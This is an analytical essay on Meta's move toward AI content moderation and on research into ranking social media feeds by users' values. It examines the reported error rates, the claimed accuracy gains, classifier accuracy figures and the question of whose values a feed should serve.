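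Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI already did half of Meta's content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, described a plan to give AI more than 90 per cent of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. Hutchinson's headline refers to 90 per cent of staff, which is a different claim, because a company could automate the easy majority of cases and keep more than a tenth of its reviewers for the rest.

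By November, some Meta employees were telling *The Guardian* that the result was a mess, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). They said the systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected and that layoffs had left "skeleton teams". Insiders are well placed to notice such failures, but their accounts cannot show how common the failures are.

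*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites counts from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. Part of the increase could come from more people reporting takedowns to the group, and the totals don't show how many takedowns were wrong.

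Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 per cent more violations. If so, the systems improved both precision and recall, although improving one usually worsens the other. But both percentages are relative to human reviewers, and Meta did not state how well those reviewers performed. For example, if reviewers wrongly removed 10 posts in a test, the systems wrongly removed about 9. If reviewers found 50 of every 100 violations, the systems found 55 and missed 45.

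The averages do not resolve the complaint about language either, because results could still be worse in a language such as Burmese. Meta's reply did not include results for each language, which would resolve it.

### The comparison with spam

In his 2021 interview with CTech, Halevy recalled that email spam had been a huge problem thirty years earlier and was now "sort of a solved problem". He hoped hate speech and misinformation would reach the same point, though he called them much harder problems.

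More than five years later, they have not, though the harms that most resemble spam have come closest. People largely agree on what a scam or a nude photograph is, and Meta reports progress on both. It removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them, although the 92 per cent is another proactive rate.

Some differences between hate speech and spam would remain even with better classifiers. A spam filter usually moves a message to a folder where the recipient can still find it. When a network wrongly removes a post, nobody in its audience can see it, and the author has to persuade the company to restore it. Mistakes therefore do more harm, and Meta's changes in 2025 gave more weight to avoiding them. People also disagree about what counts as hateful, so what a classifier has to detect changes with the policy. For misinformation in the United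 States, Meta's systems no longer receive fact-checkers' ratings to compare with new posts.

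## How does integrity relate to building human values into recommender systems?

Classifiers, reviewers and appeals all serve to decide whether a post breaks a rule. Both versions of *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* end by discussing borderline content, where that decision doesn't help. Halevy and colleagues write that such content is a major source of users' negative experiences. The company could show people less of it, but whether a post will upset a particular person is highly subjective, and users may see the company's attempt to judge this as interference.

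Halevy came to treat integrity as part of the larger problem of building people's values into recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the items in each user's feed.

### From fewer bad experiences to better ones

The 2020 version of the survey *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* gives social media two goals, more positive experiences and fewer negative ones, though nearly all of it concerns the latter. In an April 2021 interview with CTech, Halevy said that the opportunity lay in creating more positive experiences, adding that this was only his own view. He wanted AI tools to help him be his "best self". Such a tool would advise him through the day and keep what it knew about him private. It would need to know the user well, whereas a system that removes violating posts applies a set of rules. The 2022 version of the survey leaves out the goal of more positive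 experiences and says instead that companies must balance integrity against engagement and meaningful interactions between users.

In his May 2021 ADM+S talk, Halevy described three ways to handle offensive posts. The network can remove clear violations and downrank borderline posts for everyone. It could also decide separately for each user whether to downrank a borderline post, because people and cultures differ in how much bare skin they accept and which phrases offend them. He reasoned that feeds are already personalized, so this decision could be too. He offered this as a possibility and did not say that Facebook did it.

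Halevy also argued that many bad experiences come less from clear violations than from ranking systems whose values differ from those of the people using them. He called integrity "one aspect of human value alignment", which means making an AI system act on the values of the people and societies it serves. He gave no figures for how many bad experiences had each cause, so the claim is an insider's judgement. It would be hard to check, because a company would need to measure how much each post hurt each viewer, and Halevy thought nobody yet knew how to do that.

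Halevy discussed both subjects in a 2022 keynote in Stockholm called "Human Values and Integrity in Social Media Recommendations". According to Digital Futures, a research centre at the city's KTH university, he spent the first half on AI for integrity and the second on human values, drawing on a study with experts in psychology, law, policy and journalism as well as computing.

### What happens to the posts that remain

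*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) has 21 authors from Meta, Google, Spotify, the BBC, universities and civil society groups. It defines values as what a person or group considers important in life. It takes its definition of integrity from the survey and treats integrity, fairness, well-being and human rights as overlapping ways of talking about values.

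The paper describes a simplified recommender with four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's policies, and the authors cite the survey again here. Candidate generation cuts the remaining items, potentially billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. Ranking scores each candidate. Re-ranking then compares the top items with one another, for example to stop one topic from filling the feed. The authors say little about moderation and concentrate on what the system selects from the items that pass it.

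Most of that selection happens in ranking. A post's score usually combines the predicted chances that the user will comment, share or respond in other ways with other signals, such as the credibility of the source. Suppose a network multiplies the chance of a comment by 10 and adds the chance of a like. A post that starts an argument, with a 10 per cent chance of a comment and a 5 per cent chance of a like, scores 1.05. A friend's request for support, with a 4 per cent chance of a comment and a 30 per cent chance of a like, scores 0.70 and appears lower down.

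Now suppose the network scores each post from 0 to 1 for "supportiveness" and adds half of that score to the post's total. If the argument gets 0.1 and the request gets 0.9, the totals become 1.10 and 1.15, and the request moves ahead. Neither post broke a rule, so moderation could not have changed their order.

In practice the stages overlap. Stray and colleagues note that platforms use the same kind of content analysis to demote posts as to remove them, and demotion takes effect in the ranking. No ranking score can restore a post that moderation has removed, but downranking is a penalty that a post may overcome if it is likely enough to draw comments.

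### Why "values" and not only "harms"

People asked Stray and colleagues why they wrote about values instead of harms, which can seem more urgent. They concede that the difference is sometimes only wording, since a harm arises when a recommender acts against someone's values. Their main argument is that a recommender needs an objective. A news feed should not promote falsehoods, but that rule doesn't determine which of thousands of true stories it should show. Similarly, critics who say social media should stop optimising for engagement still have to say what it should optimise for.

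They also borrow from medical ethics, whose core principles include doing good as well as avoiding harm. On this view, the European Union's Digital Services Act, then still a proposal, was too narrow because its requirement that large platforms assess and reduce risks covered only harms. Companies also usually do this work after they have built the system. Considering values during design could affect what engineers build.

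Some harms also escape a system that judges one post at a time. An endless stream of diet videos may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, even if a single one would be harmless. No video breaks a rule, so moderators have nothing to remove. Stray and colleagues describe a method by Singh and colleagues that is applied to the whole sequence of items each user receives. It penalises the recommender according to how much unhealthy material the most exposed users get, and it improved both the worst cases and the average. Someone still has to decide what counts as unhealthy, and whether to override a user who has asked for diet videos.

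In the journal version, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) list 32 values, including safety and accuracy. Of the survey's two most prominent problems, hate speech falls under safety and misinformation under accuracy. The 2022 paper gives hate speech moderation as an example of a design that promotes safety. Under freedom of expression, it lists appeals for people whose posts the platform has removed. An integrity system therefore already has to balance at least two values, safety and freedom of expression.

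The authors made the list by refining earlier compilations with the help of about 40 workshop participants, almost all based in the United States. They tried to correct for this narrow base by adding ideas from other traditions, including African philosophies that emphasise bonds between people. They do not claim that the list is universal.

### A classifier for good posts

One signal that Stray and colleagues mention is whether an item tends to inspire people. It comes from *Detecting Inspiring Content on Social Media* (Ignat, Boureau and colleagues, 2021), which Halevy co-wrote with three others. The method, fine-tuning a pretrained language model on labelled posts, is also used to detect hate speech, but here the platform would rank the detected posts higher in the feed.

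Inspiring posts are rare, so the researchers first searched Reddit for posts with comments containing "inspir" or "uplift". Three annotators then judged each post. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A post counted as inspiring if at least one annotator thought it was, and for about a quarter of the inspiring posts in the final collection, only one did. The collection had 5,796 inspiring posts and an equal number of other posts.

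The best model classified 87 per cent of the Reddit test posts correctly. When the researchers trained it on Facebook posts instead, its accuracy on Reddit fell to 68 per cent. Half the test posts were inspiring, which makes the task easier than finding inspiring posts in a real feed. If only 1 post in 100 were inspiring and the model were right 87 per cent of the time on both kinds, it would flag 1,374 of every 10,000 posts, of which only 87 would be inspiring. These mistakes do less harm than moderation mistakes, which can remove a user's post, because they only move an ordinary post higher in the feed.

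Ignat and colleagues (2021) suggest that inspiring content might displace hate speech and misinformation, citing the integrity survey on those harms. This is plausible because a feed has limited room near the top, but promoting an inspiring post may push down a dull post instead of a hateful one, and the researchers did not test which happens. Ignat and Lakshmy (2024) later wrote in *Cross-cultural Inspiration Detection and Analysis in Real and LLM-generated Social Media Data* that recommenders can reduce harms this way, citing the 2021 paper, which had only proposed the idea.

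An inspiring post is not always a good one. The annotators' instructions included "a motivation to act" in the definition of inspiring but did not specify which actions counted, so a rousing speech for a violent cause would fit. Ignat and colleagues filtered out posts with offensive language before annotation, so even their search for good content began with a form of moderation.

### Whose values?

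In 2021, someone in Halevy's audience asked what would happen if the software were aligned with users whose values were bad, such as members of far-right groups. It might show them more of what they already believed and strengthen those beliefs.

Halevy accepted the risk and said that Facebook removed extreme groups but that borderline material remained. He distinguished an individual's values from society's and said it was an open question whether, when the two conflict, a network should always give people what they want or protect them in ways that some would find paternalistic.

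The listener who studied hate speech against women objected that the harm other readers do to the women it targets is not a conflict of values. Facebook's ban on hate speech answers her objection for posts that break the rules. Halevy conceded that the question still arises with borderline posts, and he had no example ready.

Her objection is especially damaging to personalised downranking. Suppose 1,000 people would normally see a borderline post that demeans women, and 700 of them would find it offensive. If the network hides it from those 700, nobody who sees it is offended, and a measure of bad experiences would show no harm. But the other 300 still see it, and they are the people whose behaviour towards women she was worried about. Downranking the post for everyone would also reduce the number of them who see it.

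An audience member then gave the kind of example Halevy had lacked. Some groups share fixed ideas about the role of women without quite engaging in hate speech, and the audience member asked whether the network should show them more of the same. Halevy compared such ideas to political opinions, which people have a democratic right to hold and share. He said that letting people share them did not mean Facebook was aligning with their values, and that no social network wanted to be the world's police force.

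This is a good defence of allowing the posts, but the question was about recommending them. A network can leave a post up without placing it at the top of anyone's feed, so the company does more than tolerate speech when its ranking system promotes a post for matching a group's values.

Facebook had sometimes put a shared interest ahead of individual preference, regardless of users' own values. Halevy told the same audience that the company placed authoritative information after posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 elections to give users "a common reality".

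Integrity is part of value alignment only if alignment includes the values of society. A feed containing hate speech would better match the preferences of someone who enjoys it, but integrity enforcement deliberately withholds it. Stray and colleagues do include society's values, and they count the interests of people who don't use a platform. They discuss adding up everyone's preferences but point out that designers must still decide whose preferences count, and may need to protect some rights against majority preferences. Removing a post works like such a right, because the post stays down however many users want it. A ranking penalty gives weaker protection. Stray and colleagues list the remaining conflict among their open problems, saying that users should have substantial control but that it is less clear what to do when this harms them or others.

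### A test with real feeds

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues built a working version of value-based ranking for X (formerly Twitter). They used 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including caring, tradition, achievement and tolerance. GPT-4o scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Its scores differed from the consensus of human annotators by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 for a typical individual annotator.

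Each user gives every value a weight between −1 and 1. The system multiplies each post's scores by these weights, adds the results and sorts the feed by the total. For a user who sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, a post that scores 6 for caring and 2 for achievement gets a total of 6 − 1 = 5.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise the re-ranked feeds. In the first experiment, 141 users in the United States filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one sorted by a value they held strongly, and picked the one that contained more of that value. They were right in 76.1 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 users set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time if they had changed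 one value and 61.5 per cent if they had changed more than one. The lower figure is more relevant to a real product because people usually care about several values at once.

The study also offers some support for Halevy's claim that ranking systems favor different values from those users hold. Among participants who could adjust all 19 sliders, the order they created had almost no relation to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order. But a random shuffle would also score about 0, so this doesn't show that the new feeds were better. The direction of the change is more telling. Pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in X's feeds, while the users' own settings gave the largest boost to values concerned with other people's welfare. However, each person used the system for only one session, and the researchers did not test whether anyone would keep choosing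 such a feed.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise that users might exclude every value but their own. They suggest, but did not test, limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual level in the population, or looking for posts that express opposing values but still appeal widely.

Another weakness of the scoring is that a post that contradicts a value gets 0 for it, the same as an unrelated post. An attack on a religious minority would therefore score no lower for tolerance than a photo of a meal. If the attack also appealed strongly to tradition, it could rise in the feed of a user who had turned tradition up, even if they had also turned tolerance up. Stopping it would require moderation or a separate classifier for hostility.

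The main results all concern the feed's own user. The researchers did not examine whether a value-ranked feed changed how its user treated other people, which was the harm Halevy's questioner had described. Halevy thought such effects were tremendously hard to isolate, because even keen users spend only part of the day on a network and are influenced by many other things. An experiment that changed some users' feeds and then surveyed only those users would miss this harm, since the person harmed may be a colleague or neighbour who never uses the network.
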